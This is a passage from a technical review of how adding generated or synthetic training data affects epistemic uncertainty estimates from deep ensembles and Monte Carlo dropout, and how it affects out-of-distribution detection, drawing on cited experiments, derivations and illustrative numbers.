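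How much the outside data helps depends on how well it matches the task. Wang and colleagues fitted formulas for the number of generated CIFAR-10 images that raise accuracy as much as a given number of further real ones. Starting from 5,000 real images, the formulas give:

| Further real images to match | Images from a generator trained on the 5,000 | Images from pretrained Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
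|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6,700 | 16,100 |
| 15,000 | 67,000 | 202,000 |

Stable Diffusion learned from a vast collection of web images, but its output was less useful here than that of a generator trained only on the 5,000 images. The mismatch between generated and real images was worse for blood cells, where Stable Diffusion 3 could not draw the named cell types at all. The formulas are rough, and for 25,000 real images the first one gives a generated image more value than a real one. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' conclusion that matching real images always takes more generated ones.

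Outside information can be added without a generator. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) proposes, as a stricter baseline, training on relevant real images retrieved from the generator's own pretraining data. Kua and Song cite it as evidence that retrieved images can match or beat generated ones on natural-image benchmarks. Generated images are still useful when the pretraining data is private or too large to download.

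If a user leaves a pretrained generator unchanged, bootstrap resampling of the user's data can't make the ensemble's uncertainty reflect errors the generator learned from web images. Every resample is paired with the same generator and therefore the same errors, so the ensemble members will not disagree about them.

### Synthetic labels with a real estimate of their error

*Prediction-powered inference* uses synthetic labels to reduce uncertainty but takes the estimate of their error from real labels. It needs n real inputs with true labels, a much larger number N of real inputs without labels, and a model f that can label both. To estimate an average, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) corrects the model's average label by its average error on the labelled examples:

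$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(\tilde x_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big),\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(y-f)}{n}.$$

Suppose a hospital wants to know how common a disease is among 10,000 patients who have had scans. A model flags 30% of the scans. The hospital also has biopsies for 100 other patients, chosen at random, and 36 of them have the disease. The model missed eight of those 36 and flagged two healthy patients. The correction to the 30% figure is (8 − 2)/100, or 6 percentage points.

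| Method | Estimate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 biopsies alone | 36% | 4.8 |
| 10,000 model labels, taken as real | 30% | 0.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 36% | 3.1 |

Treating the model's labels as real gives a precise but wrong estimate. Prediction-powered inference gains less precision, because the gain is limited by how much the model's errors vary, and those errors can be measured only from the 100 biopsies. With a poor model, it can be less precise than using the biopsies alone. If the model labelled scans by coin toss, the standard error would be 6.9 points. *PPI++* (2023) guards against this by tuning a weight λ on the synthetic labels, where λ = 0 uses only the real labels.

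The idea extends to training. Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, give the loss for a model with parameters θ, where $\hat y$ is a synthetic label:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell(\theta;\tilde x_j,\hat y_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)-\lambda\,\ell(\theta;x_i,\hat y_i)\big].$$

On average, the two λ terms cancel, leaving the true expected loss no matter how bad the synthetic labels are. Simply mixing real and synthetic data doesn't include this correction. Simeone and Romano cite an analysis in which the mismatch between the two leaves an error floor unless the user discards essentially all the synthetic data.

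The cancellation depends on conditions that ordinary augmentation violates. The unlabelled inputs must come from the real distribution, so the cancellation fails if a generator produces the images as well as the labels. The labelled examples must also be a random subset, as Abdel-Azim and colleagues stress. If doctors order biopsies only for suspicious scans, the model's errors on those patients may differ from its errors on the rest. The method also estimates the error of an average or a parameter, not the uncertainty of a prediction for one patient, so it can't replace disagreement between ensemble members.

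A related method applies to single predictions. It produces *prediction sets*, lists of labels that should include the right one with, say, 90% probability. Simeone and Romano describe a version that uses synthetic data to shorten the lists, but never makes them shorter than lists computed from real data alone at a lower target, such as 85%. Poor synthetic data can then lower that probability by at most 5 percentage points, a limit the user sets in advance.

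### How to judge a fall in uncertainty

When an ensemble's mutual information falls after a user adds m generated samples, the user can judge how much of the fall is justified by comparing it with the fall in log loss, and so in regret, on held-out real data that neither the generator nor the ensemble has used. The user can also compare these changes with the changes in mutual information and log loss from adding m further real samples instead. A user with no spare real data can set aside part of the training set and add it back for this second comparison.

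Kua and Song's results allow the second comparison for accuracy. They trained classifiers on 9,000 real images, on those images plus 9,000 generated by VP-SDE, the best generator in this setting, and on 18,000 real images. Training used the same number of weight updates for both larger sets.

| Dataset | Classifier | 9,000 real (%) | 9,000 real + 9,000 generated (%) | 18,000 real (%) | Share of the real gain |
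|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 84.20 | 86.26 | 90.24 | 34% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 69.74 | 74.97 | 77.44 | 68% |
| CIFAR-10 | Swin-T | 68.63 | 75.71 | 77.34 | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNeXt-V2 | 61.04 | 71.01 | 71.04 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 51.07 | 55.39 | 64.94 | 31% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT | 36.61 | 39.82 | 46.15 | 34% |
| CIFAR-100 | Swin-T | 28.84 | 37.02 | 41.15 | 66% |
| CIFAR-100 | ConvNeXt-V2 | 24.57 | 26.99 | 30.62 | 40% |

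A generated image was thus worth between a third of a real one and nearly a whole one, depending on the classifier. Counting each generated sample as a fixed fraction of a real one could not give the right uncertainty for all four designs.

Some invented numbers show how to use both comparisons for an ensemble:

| Training data | Mutual information (nats) | Log loss on held-out real data (nats) |
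|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 real + 1,000 further real | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 real + 1,000 generated | 0.05 | 0.47 |

The additional real samples cut log loss by 0.06 nats and mutual information by 0.03, while the generated samples cut them by 0.03 and 0.05. At the rate set by the real data, a 0.03 improvement in log loss would justify a fall of about 0.015 in mutual information, so most of the fall from the generated samples is not justified by better predictions. We need the comparison with real data because an ensemble's mutual information may not have matched its regret even before any samples were added.

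The fall in epistemic uncertainty from adding m real samples is a benchmark that a generator with good assumptions or outside knowledge may beat, but then the held-out log loss should improve at least as much. Holding back real data weakens the generator. When Kua and Song cut the CIFAR-10 training set to a fifth, their lower bound on VP-SDE's distance from the real images rose from 0.03 to 0.13. A trial on part of the data may therefore undervalue a generator fitted to all of it.

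Averages over the whole test set can hide overconfidence in small groups, so the user should repeat the comparison within each group that received many generated samples. This is hardest for the rarest groups, which need the check most, because they have so little real data to test on. A hospital with ten real patients of a rare type can set aside perhaps five for testing, too few to measure a change in log loss with any precision.

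## Whether disagreement between models reflects missing data

Comparing the fall in mutual information with the fall in log loss is useful only if mutual information measures a shortage of data. If disagreement depends mostly on random starting weights, network width or the dropout rate, synthetic data may change it for reasons unrelated to what the model has yet to learn. Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout generate disagreement in different ways, so they need to be considered separately.

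### Resampling the data and restarting the training

For a well-behaved statistical model, we know how quickly mutual information should fall as data accumulates. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, derived an approximation for large n:

$$\mathrm{MI}\approx\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\frac{\sigma_k^2}{p_k}.$$

Here $p_k$ is the true probability of class k, and $\sigma_k^2/n$ is the variance of the model's estimate of it across fresh datasets of size n. Doubling the data halves mutual information. The derivation assumes that some setting of the weights gives the true probabilities and that the data are enough to identify it. Jain and Bates concede that both assumptions look doubtful for deep networks.

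They also proved, under similar assumptions, that the bootstrap gives the right answer for large n. It trains a network on each of many reweighted versions of the dataset and computes mutual information across the networks. A trained network depends on its dataset D′ and on the random seed s, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. Writing p for its predicted probabilities, the bootstrap estimate splits into two parts:

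$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_{D',s}[p]\big)-\mathbb{E}_{D'}\big[H(\mathbb{E}_s[p])\big]}_{\text{data sampling}}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D'}\big[H(\mathbb{E}_s[p])-\mathbb{E}_s[H(p)]\big]}_{\text{training randomness}}.$$

The data-sampling part is the variation between datasets after averaging over seeds within each dataset. The training-randomness part is the variation between seeds within one dataset. An ordinary deep ensemble trains every member on the full dataset, so disagreement between its members measures only the training-randomness part.

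Jain and Bates measured both parts on four tasks. For each task, they trained one ensemble on the full dataset and one on each of ten reweighted versions of it, with ten networks per ensemble. For ImageNet, they used four versions and four networks per ensemble. The ratios below are slopes of lines fitted through the test examples, and the last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Task | Training examples | Data sampling ÷ training randomness | Deep ensemble ÷ training randomness | Deep ensemble as a share of the total |
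|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 78% |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 0.50 | 0.91 | 61% |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 54% |
| News topics | 120,000 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 62% |

Training randomness accounted for the larger part of epistemic uncertainty in every case, and deep ensembles reproduced that part well. Their estimates also ranked test examples in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.96. By this measure, an ordinary ensemble trained on real data already misses between a fifth and a half of its epistemic uncertainty.

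The size of the data-sampling part is less certain than it appears in the table. Jain and Bates gave every example a random weight instead of leaving some out. Wu and Williamson found that such weights can have no effect on a large network, so this method may underestimate the effect of a fresh dataset. But an average over ten seeds also contains some seed noise, which the calculation counts as data sampling. When disagreements are small, this noise adds roughly one over the number of seeds to the ratio, or 0.1 for the ensembles of ten and 0.25 for ImageNet. That is about half of the ratio for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

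Networks trained from different starting weights disagree mainly where the data are consistent with several answers, so they can disagree more when data are scarce. But averaging over more of these networks removes this variation without any new data, and Jain and Bates suggest that a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more effectively than collecting more data. Disagreement between the networks is therefore an indirect measure of missing data, and experiments have to test how well it works.

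### One generated dataset for every member

Suppose all members train on the same real and generated examples. We can apply the same split by letting D′ stand for the real data, the generator and the generated samples together. The data-sampling part then covers everything that would change with a fresh real dataset, including the generator.

The training-randomness part will probably fall, because the members now have m more examples in common. The data-sampling part need not fall with it. A generator makes different mistakes when fitted to different real datasets, and networks that learn those mistakes may vary more from package to package than networks trained on real data alone. Some invented numbers, starting from the CIFAR-10 ratio of 0.21, show the consequence:

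| Training data | Training randomness (nats) | Data sampling (nats) | Total (nats) | Ensemble's estimate (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.100 | 0.021 | 0.121 | 0.100 |
| With generated samples, stable generator | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.041 | 0.020 |
| With generated samples, unstable generator | 0.020 | 0.060 | 0.080 | 0.020 |

The ensemble's estimate of uncertainty falls by 80% with either generator, but total uncertainty falls by only 66% with the stable generator and 34% with the unstable one. Training each member on its own bootstrap resample, with its own generator, would make disagreement between members reflect the uncertainty that the estimate now misses.

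The small contribution from data sampling that Jain and Bates found in ordinary training offers little reassurance about training on generated data. The ensemble's estimate is adequate as long as training randomness contributes most, and shared generated samples are likely to reduce that contribution.

### Weight decay and dataset size in dropout

Monte Carlo dropout has no restarts, and its link to dataset size runs through the training settings. Gal and Ghahramani's Bayesian interpretation connects these settings in regression by

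$$\tau=\frac{(1-\delta)\,\ell^2}{2n\lambda}.$$

- δ is the dropout rate, the probability of switching off a unit.
- ℓ is the prior length-scale. A larger ℓ expresses a stronger prior belief in small weights and smooth functions.
- λ is the weight decay, the strength of the penalty on large weights.
- τ is the noise precision, or one over the variance of the noise in the data.

The predictive variance is 1/τ (the aleatoric part) plus the variance of the outputs over the dropout passes (the epistemic part).

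If a user adds m generated samples to n real ones and leaves the dropout rate, length-scale and weight decay alone, τ falls to n/(n + m) of its original value. With 1,000 real examples, 9,000 generated ones and an original noise variance of 0.04, the implied noise variance rises to 0.4 and the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.63, even if the generated samples are as clean as the real ones. To keep the original noise level, the user would have to divide the weight decay by ten.

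In this formula, fixing the weight decay also keeps the product of dataset size and precision constant, so the 10,000 examples together carry only as much weight against the prior as the original 1,000 did. That total is right if the generated samples add no information, but only by accident, and it discounts the real examples as heavily as the generated ones. Classification has no noise precision to adjust, so keeping the weight decay fixed as n grows implies a larger ℓ, which means a stronger prior.

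### The spread at a fixed dropout rate

Critics of Monte Carlo dropout object that the variance over passes does not shrink towards zero as data accumulates, because the user fixes the dropout rate in advance. A linear model makes the objection precise. Let k units each contribute a weight $w_i$ to the output. Dropout switches each unit off with probability δ and scales up the survivors to keep the average output the same. Training on measurements with average $\bar x$ then minimises, apart from a constant,

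$$\Big(\bar x-\sum_i w_i\Big)^2+r\sum_i w_i^2,\qquad r=\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

The solution gives every unit the weight $\bar x/(k+r)$, and the standard deviation of the output over dropout passes is

$$|\bar x|\,\frac{\sqrt{kr}}{k+r}.$$

The spread does not depend on the number of measurements. With 100 units, a dropout rate of 0.5 and an average of 1, the spread is 0.099. This is very close to the correct standard error for 100 measurements with a standard deviation of 1. For 10,000 such measurements, the correct standard error is 0.01, but the spread is still 0.099. Lowering the dropout rate to 0.1 changes the spread to 0.033, and doubling the average doubles the spread.

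Adding generated samples drawn around $\bar x$ would also leave this spread almost unchanged. A linear dropout model would therefore avoid the overconfidence of the earlier Gaussian example, because its spread does not depend directly on the number of training examples.

The objection applies less directly to classifiers, because the softmax layer compresses large scores. Suppose a two-class network has a score difference of 3 between the classes, and dropout shifts it by 0.3 either way. Its mutual information is 0.0020 nats. If more data makes the network more confident and triples both figures, to 9 and 0.9, mutual information falls to 0.00005 nats, because the probabilities barely move even though the scores vary more. A dropout classifier's mutual information can therefore fall as data accumulates, but this happens through rising confidence, which may or may not be justified.

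### Measurements on smaller training sets

Researchers can test whether disagreement reflects missing data by removing some of the real data and seeing whether disagreement rises. Wen, Tran and Ba (2020) did this on CIFAR-10 in *BatchEnsemble*, the paper that introduced the ensemble with shared weights. They measured diversity as the share of test images on which two members predicted different classes, divided by the error rate. Dropout's diversity was the same with 100%, 50% and 20% of the training images. They call this a significant flaw. Deep ensembles were much more diverse when data were limited. Their explanation is that networks trained on little data stay close to their starting weights, which differ between deep ensemble members but not between dropout passes.

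Dividing disagreement by the error rate complicates their conclusion. The dropout model's error rose from 4.6% with all the training images to 15.5% with a fifth of them, so if the ratio of disagreement to error stayed constant, disagreement itself must have more than tripled. An increase roughly in proportion to error is desirable if disagreement is meant to track error. The result still counts against dropout compared with deep ensembles, but it doesn't show that dropout's disagreement is unaffected by the amount of data.

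In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained a deep ensemble of ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of increasing size. Above about 1,000 images, average mutual information on test images fell as the training set grew, as it should. Below that, it rose with more data. With the smallest training sets, mutual information was about the same for correct and incorrect predictions, so it was little help in identifying mistakes.

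Fellaji and Pennerath then varied the size of the training set and the width of networks with two hidden layers, using ensembles of ten networks and dropout with 30 passes. On MNIST digits, mutual information fell for both methods as the training set grew. It also fell as the networks got wider, although a network with more parameters can fit the same data in more ways and should be more uncertain. On CIFAR-10, mutual information collapsed for wide networks trained on few images, where theory predicts it should be highest. They call this collapse the "epistemic uncertainty hole". In that region, mutual information tended to be lower for photographs of house numbers than for CIFAR-10 test images, which made the house numbers appear more familiar. The same happened for narrow networks trained on many images.

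*On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues, 2024), a larger study that followed the same year, increased the training set in steps from 0.5% of the available examples to all of them, always keeping the earlier examples. For SVHN (house-number photographs) and CIFAR-10, the networks used features from a pretrained network. The table gives the percentage of steps at which average mutual information fell, over several network widths.

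| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 100% | 92% | 77% |
| Dropout with label smoothing | 78% | 55% | 38% |
| Deep ensemble | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| Conflictual deep ensemble | 100% | 97% | 98% |

On CIFAR-10, disagreement moved in the right direction in less than half of the steps for the deep ensemble and in about three-quarters of them for dropout. This reverses the ranking that Wen, Tran and Ba's experiment suggests. The percentages reflect the direction of each step but not its size, so many small rises could outnumber a few large falls. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that disagreement closely tracks the amount of data in deep ensembles but is unaffected by it in dropout.

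Fellaji and colleagues also proved that, with an exact posterior, mutual information cannot increase on average when new independent examples are added. The expected decrease equals the information that a new label gives about the test label. They conclude that the fault lies in how networks approximate the posterior, not in mutual information as a measure. The proof requires the new label to come from the true process, so it does not cover labels from a generator fitted only to the existing data.

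Their remedy, the conflictual deep ensemble, uses artificial labels. Each member favours a different class, and training adds the equivalent of one fake label of that class for every 20 real ones. These fake labels make the members disagree more where real data are scarce. Average accuracy was slightly higher than for an ordinary deep ensemble on all three datasets. Label smoothing reduced disagreement because it pushes every dropout pass towards the same even distribution. Artificial labels can therefore strengthen or weaken the response to missing data, depending on whether the members receive different labels or the same ones.

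### Networks that agree whatever the data

Disagreement can also disappear through averaging. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) groups networks into several ensembles, treats each ensemble as a single member and measures how much the ensembles disagree. As the ensembles grow, their averages converge on the same prediction, so their disagreement goes to zero however uncertain the individual networks are. When disagreements are small, the mutual information between ensembles of M networks is about 1/M of that between single networks.

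To demonstrate this, Kirsch took 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and grouped them first as 24 single networks, then as 12 pairs, and so on up to two ensembles of 12. As the groups grew, mutual information on the house-number photographs concentrated at smaller values and OOD detection slowly got worse, even though the networks and their training data stayed the same.

Kirsch suggests that wide networks do something similar internally by averaging over many units, which would explain the effect of width that Fellaji and Pennerath found. When Kirsch repeated their MNIST experiment, mutual information again fell as the networks became wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch then trained masks to select ten subnetworks from one wide network. These subnetworks recovered most of the mutual information of an ensemble of ten separately trained networks of that width. Kirsch says this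 result is consistent with the hypothesis but does not prove it. The masks were also trained to make the subnetworks differ, which may have created some of the disagreement.

Graph neural networks, which make predictions about linked items such as road junctions or atoms in a molecule, show little disagreement even at ordinary sizes. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested ensembles of five networks on eight datasets. In classification, mutual information rarely exceeded a tenth of its maximum. The ensembles assigned less than 1% more probability to the correct labels than a single network did, compared with about 20% more in well-known image experiments. Ensembles of ten gave nearly identical results. On a road-traffic dataset, the ensemble had a log loss of 2.39, worse than the 1.37 of a baseline that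 makes the same prediction everywhere.

Vieira and colleagues trace this agreement to the way graph networks mix information between neighbouring nodes, which makes predictions change gradually across the graph. All members fit the labels at the training nodes, so their differences are close to zero there. If predictions also change little from node to node, the differences can't grow large in between. For members that fit the training labels exactly, the total variance between members over all nodes obeys

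$$V\le\frac{\rho-E_{\min}}{\lambda_U}.$$

Here ρ is the upper limit on the average roughness of a member's predictions, where roughness is the sum of squared differences across links. $E_{\min}$ is the least roughness that fits the labels, and $\lambda_U$ is larger when the unlabelled nodes are better connected to labelled ones.

The same reasoning suggests that adding a generated label can lower the limit on disagreement. If two labelled nodes are 20 links apart on a chain, adding a generated label halfway between them raises $\lambda_U$ about fourfold and cannot lower $E_{\min}$, so for the same ρ the limit falls to a quarter or less. This holds even if the generated label is wrong, as long as the members fit it. The theorem covers predictions for nodes of a graph, but image classifiers may behave similarly if they treat nearby inputs alike.

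BatchEnsemble is another reason not to assume that ensemble members will disagree. Wen, Tran and Ba reported that, with limited data, its members were as diverse as those of a deep ensemble. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods using ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds. It measured disagreement by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the members' probabilities, which is closely related to mutual information.

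| Method | CIFAR-10 | Heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.176 | 0.277 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.122 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

BatchEnsemble's members barely disagreed even on house numbers. In a smaller test on MNIST, they had almost identical weights. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute much of the conflict with the original results to scale, since Wen, Tran and Ba used wider networks and trained them for at least three times as long. Stickland and Murray tried to diversify a BatchEnsemble by varying augmentation between its members. If Zamyatin and colleagues' result holds more widely, small gains from that approach may reflect the shared weights more than the augmentation.

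Dropout disagreed less than the deep ensemble in these tests, but in the experiments of Fellaji and colleagues, dropout's average mutual information, a measure of disagreement, was between two and five times the deep ensemble's. The networks, dropout settings and training sets differed, so we can infer little about missing data from the absolute size of either estimate without comparing it with the estimate from a model of the same design trained only on real data.

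### Predictions for generated samples

The predictions below extrapolate from experiments on real training data and from the derivations above.

With several thousand real images and a moderately sized network, adding the same generated samples to every member's training data should lower a deep ensemble's mutual information on inputs that resemble those samples, whether the generator's labels are right or consistently wrong. Predictions should vary more across repeats of the whole procedure, each with new real data and a refitted generator, than the disagreement within any one ensemble suggests.

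With a few hundred real images and a large network, adding data may increase disagreement between models rather than reduce it. Fellaji and Pennerath found that mutual information, a measure of this disagreement, rose with more data until the training set reached about 1,000 images. Adding generated samples to 300 real images could have the same effect, making the ensemble look more cautious. That rise would not show that the generated samples had revealed gaps in the data, since disagreement was too low to begin with at this training set size.

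For Monte Carlo dropout at a fixed rate, the spread of the raw scores should depend on their size and hardly at all on the mixing ratio. In regression, the spread should therefore change little unless the predictions change. A user who recalculates the noise from the formula without changing the weight decay will get wider error bars, but the increase will come entirely from the aleatoric term.

In classification, dropout's mutual information should fall as the network becomes more confident. Clean-looking generated images that increase confidence should therefore lower it, even if their labels are systematically wrong. Random label errors could raise it by making the network less confident. If 15% of labels in the pool are wrong, as in the earlier example, a well-fitted network has a score difference of about 1.7. When the dropout spread is a tenth of the score difference, mutual information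 is 0.0019 nats for this network, compared with 0.00005 for the very confident network with a score difference of 9. In a deep ensemble whose members all learn the same 85% probability, mutual information would be zero. The same noisy labels could therefore move the two methods' estimates in opposite directions.

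## Whether unfamiliar inputs are still detected

An ensemble can distinguish OOD inputs from familiar ones if it gives the OOD inputs higher uncertainty scores, even if the scores are a poor measure of how much relevant training data is missing. In practice, a detector also needs a threshold above which it flags an input. Synthetic training data can damage the ranking of inputs by score, or it can leave the ranking intact but make the threshold useless.

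### Smaller scores and wrong rankings

Suppose an ensemble trained on real data gives three familiar inputs mutual information of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 nats, and three OOD inputs 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30. Every OOD input scores higher than every familiar one, so AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.10 separates the two groups. The table shows three possible effects of retraining with generated samples on these invented scores.

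| Change in the scores | Familiar inputs | OOD inputs | AUROC | Caught at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 | 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| All fall to a quarter | 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 | 0.0375, 0.050, 0.075 | 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Only familiar inputs fall to a quarter | 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 | 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| One OOD input falls to 0.01 | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 | 0.15, 0.20, 0.01 | 0.67 | 2 of 3 |

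If all scores fall to a quarter of their previous values, AUROC stays at 1, but the old threshold no longer flags any unfamiliar inputs. The threshold should therefore be chosen again after every retraining, using the scores of held-out real inputs. Held-out generated inputs are less suitable because their scores might be 0.004 nats or less, and a threshold of 0.004 would flag all three familiar real inputs as unfamiliar.

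Supporters of generated data hope that it will lower uncertainty scores only for familiar inputs, widening the gap between them and unfamiliar ones. AUROC was already 1, so it can't rise, but a wider gap would allow a wider range of thresholds that separate the two groups.

If one OOD input falls to 0.01, no threshold will help. Any threshold low enough to catch it would also reject every familiar input.

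### Generated samples outside the real data

An OOD input could fall to the bottom of the ranking in the following way. This is a deduction from how networks fit labels, not an experimental result.

Suppose an ensemble trained to tell cats from dogs is shown a fox. If it was trained only on real data, one member might give "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, which gives mutual information of 0.368 nats. If synthetic data is added, the generator's cat images might sometimes show animals with red fur and a pointed muzzle, and every member would train on these images with the label "cat". Both members may then give "cat" a probability of 0.95 for the fox, so mutual information is zero and the fox ranks among the most familiar inputs.

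Training on the generated image makes the ensemble members' predictions agree on features where they used to differ. This can happen even if the label is correct, for example when the image shows an odd but recognizable cat. A generator fitted to few images might produce such samples by blending two classes, and a pretrained one might do so by drawing on the outside data it was trained on.

If a share s of OOD inputs scores below every familiar input in this way and the other scores don't change, AUROC drops from A to (1 − s)A and FPR95 rises from F to s + (1 − s)F. With s = 0.1, an AUROC of 0.98 becomes 0.88 and an FPR95 of 5% becomes 14.5%.

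The harm depends on how many OOD inputs resemble the stray samples, and the benefits of a larger training set can outweigh it. Zhang and colleagues found that adding generated images with a low weight improved detection on average.

### Networks trained only on generated images

In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024) tested networks trained only on images from pretrained diffusion models. They used ImageNet as the familiar data, and SUN (scenes), Places (scenes) and iNaturalist (plants and animals) as the OOD data. Their detector classifies an image as familiar if the network's highest softmax probability exceeds a threshold.

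Two of the synthetic networks learned from labelled images. A third, SynCLR, is *self-supervised*, meaning that it first learned to represent images without class labels. Singh and colleagues then trained a single-layer classifier on top of it, using real ImageNet images and labels. They did the same for two self-supervised networks trained on real images, MoCo v3 and DINOv2. The table gives averages over the three OOD sets.

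| Network | Training images | ImageNet accuracy (%) | AUROC | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.2 million real | 80.1 | 0.86 | 60 |
| SynResNet50 | 1.2 million generated | 42.9 | 0.70 | 86 |
| ViT-B | 1.2 million real | 76.8 | 0.84 | 59 |
| SynViT-B | 16 million generated | 51.0 | 0.74 | 76 |
| MoCo v3 | 1.2 million real | 76.7 | 0.87 | 55 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million real | 84.5 | 0.91 | 37 |
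| SynCLR | 600 million generated | 80.5 | 0.88 | 48 |

Both supervised networks were much worse at detecting OOD images than their real-data counterparts, even though SynViT-B had 13 times as many training images. SynCLR did about as well as MoCo v3.

The prompts for SynResNet50 offer a way to look for the effect of stray samples. Each prompt placed an ImageNet object in one of the 365 kinds of scene in Places, which is also one of the OOD test sets, so the network was trained on many Places-like scenes under ImageNet labels. The prompts for SynViT-B contained only class names, so if scenery harmed detection, SynResNet50 should have lost more on scenes.

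| OOD set | Loss of AUROC, SynResNet50 | Loss of AUROC, SynViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| SUN (scenes) | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Places (scenes) | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 0.19 | 0.15 |

It lost 0.07 to 0.09 more on scenes than SynViT-B did. But both networks lost the most on iNaturalist, which the scenery can't explain. The two also differ in design and number of training images, so this is only weak evidence.

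SynCLR's prompts drew on WordNet, a dictionary of concepts, and on Wikipedia, so many of its images must have shown things outside the ImageNet classes. Those images carried no class labels, and detection did not suffer. This would make sense if images from outside the classes do harm mainly through their labels, but SynCLR differs from the supervised networks in too many other ways to settle this. SynCLR is also a poor guide to augmentation with labelled generated images, because its classifier used real labels.

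These are all single networks, and their highest softmax probability doesn't measure disagreement between ensemble members. The generated images also replaced the real ones, which greatly reduced the supervised networks' accuracy. Low accuracy harms detection by itself.

### Accuracy and the training recipe

The effect of accuracy is possible to estimate. Let a be the share of familiar images that a network classifies correctly. Write $A_c$ for the AUROC when the detector has to separate OOD images from these correctly classified images, and $A_w$ for the AUROC when it has to separate them from the misclassified ones. Then

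$$\text{AUROC}=a\,A_c+(1-a)\,A_w .$$

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured $A_c$ and $A_w$ for 56 networks, using the same softmax score as Singh and colleagues. $A_c$ was 0.907 and $A_w$ was only 0.677. $A_w$ is lower because networks tend to give low-confidence predictions on familiar images they misclassify, so the detector wrongly flags them as OOD.

With these values, an accuracy of 80.1% gives an AUROC of 0.86 and an accuracy of 42.9% gives 0.78. Lower accuracy would account for about half of the drop from 0.86 to 0.70 between ResNet50 and SynResNet50, and for 0.06 of the 0.10 drop for ViT-B. This estimate is rough because it assumes that $A_c$ and $A_w$ stay the same in a much worse network and on different OOD images. Still, much of the damage that Singh and colleagues found should disappear when users add generated images to their real ones,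 because accuracy then falls little, if at all.

Training changes that raise accuracy may not improve detection. Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 recipes for training ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The recipes included Mixup and other augmentation, training on images altered to fool the network, and longer or more elaborate training schedules. They tested 21 detection methods on each network, using eight OOD sets that ranged from images resembling ImageNet classes to handwritten digits.

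Among networks no more accurate than the standard one (76.2%), those with higher accuracy tended to detect OOD images better (rank correlation 0.38). Among the more accurate networks, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). Krumpl and colleagues attribute the drop to strong regularisation. Mixup and similar techniques narrowed the range of the networks' highest raw scores, so the scores for familiar and OOD images overlapped more.

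The best recipe also depended on the detector. Krumpl and colleagues divided the variation in AUROC among its possible causes:

- The kind of OOD image accounted for 34%.
- The particular pairing of recipe and detector accounted for 21%, far more than either the recipe or the detector did by itself. Without the OOD images closest to ImageNet, which all detectors find hard, this share rose to 33%.

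Changes in the training recipe hurt detectors that use only the network's output more than those that use distances or statistics of its internal features. Mutual information and predictive entropy are computed from output probabilities, so one would expect them to be sensitive to these changes too. But Krumpl and colleagues tested neither ensembles nor Monte Carlo dropout, and their augmented images were altered or blended versions of real ones, not samples from a generator.

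Singh and colleagues' tests with different prompts also show that accuracy can improve without better detection. With 16 million generated images, adding descriptive captions to the class names raised SynViT-B's accuracy from 51% to 60% but left FPR95 on SUN at 74%. Wrapping the class names in standard phrases raised accuracy to 55% but worsened FPR95 to 80%. Increasing the number of images from 4 million to 16 million changed FPR95 by at most two percentage points for any kind of prompt.

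### Mixing real and generated images

Singh and colleagues also tested detection in networks trained on mixtures of real and generated images, but only on SUN. They used versions of CLIP, which learns to match images to captions and classifies an image by choosing the class name that fits it best. They kept the total number of training images fixed, so generated images replaced some of the real ones. The table gives FPR95 as a percentage.

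| Total training images | Real | Real and generated | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 92 | 86 | 86 |
| 128 million | 84 | 81 | 75 |
| 256 million | 81 | 82 | 75 |
| 371 million | 82 | 78 | 75 |

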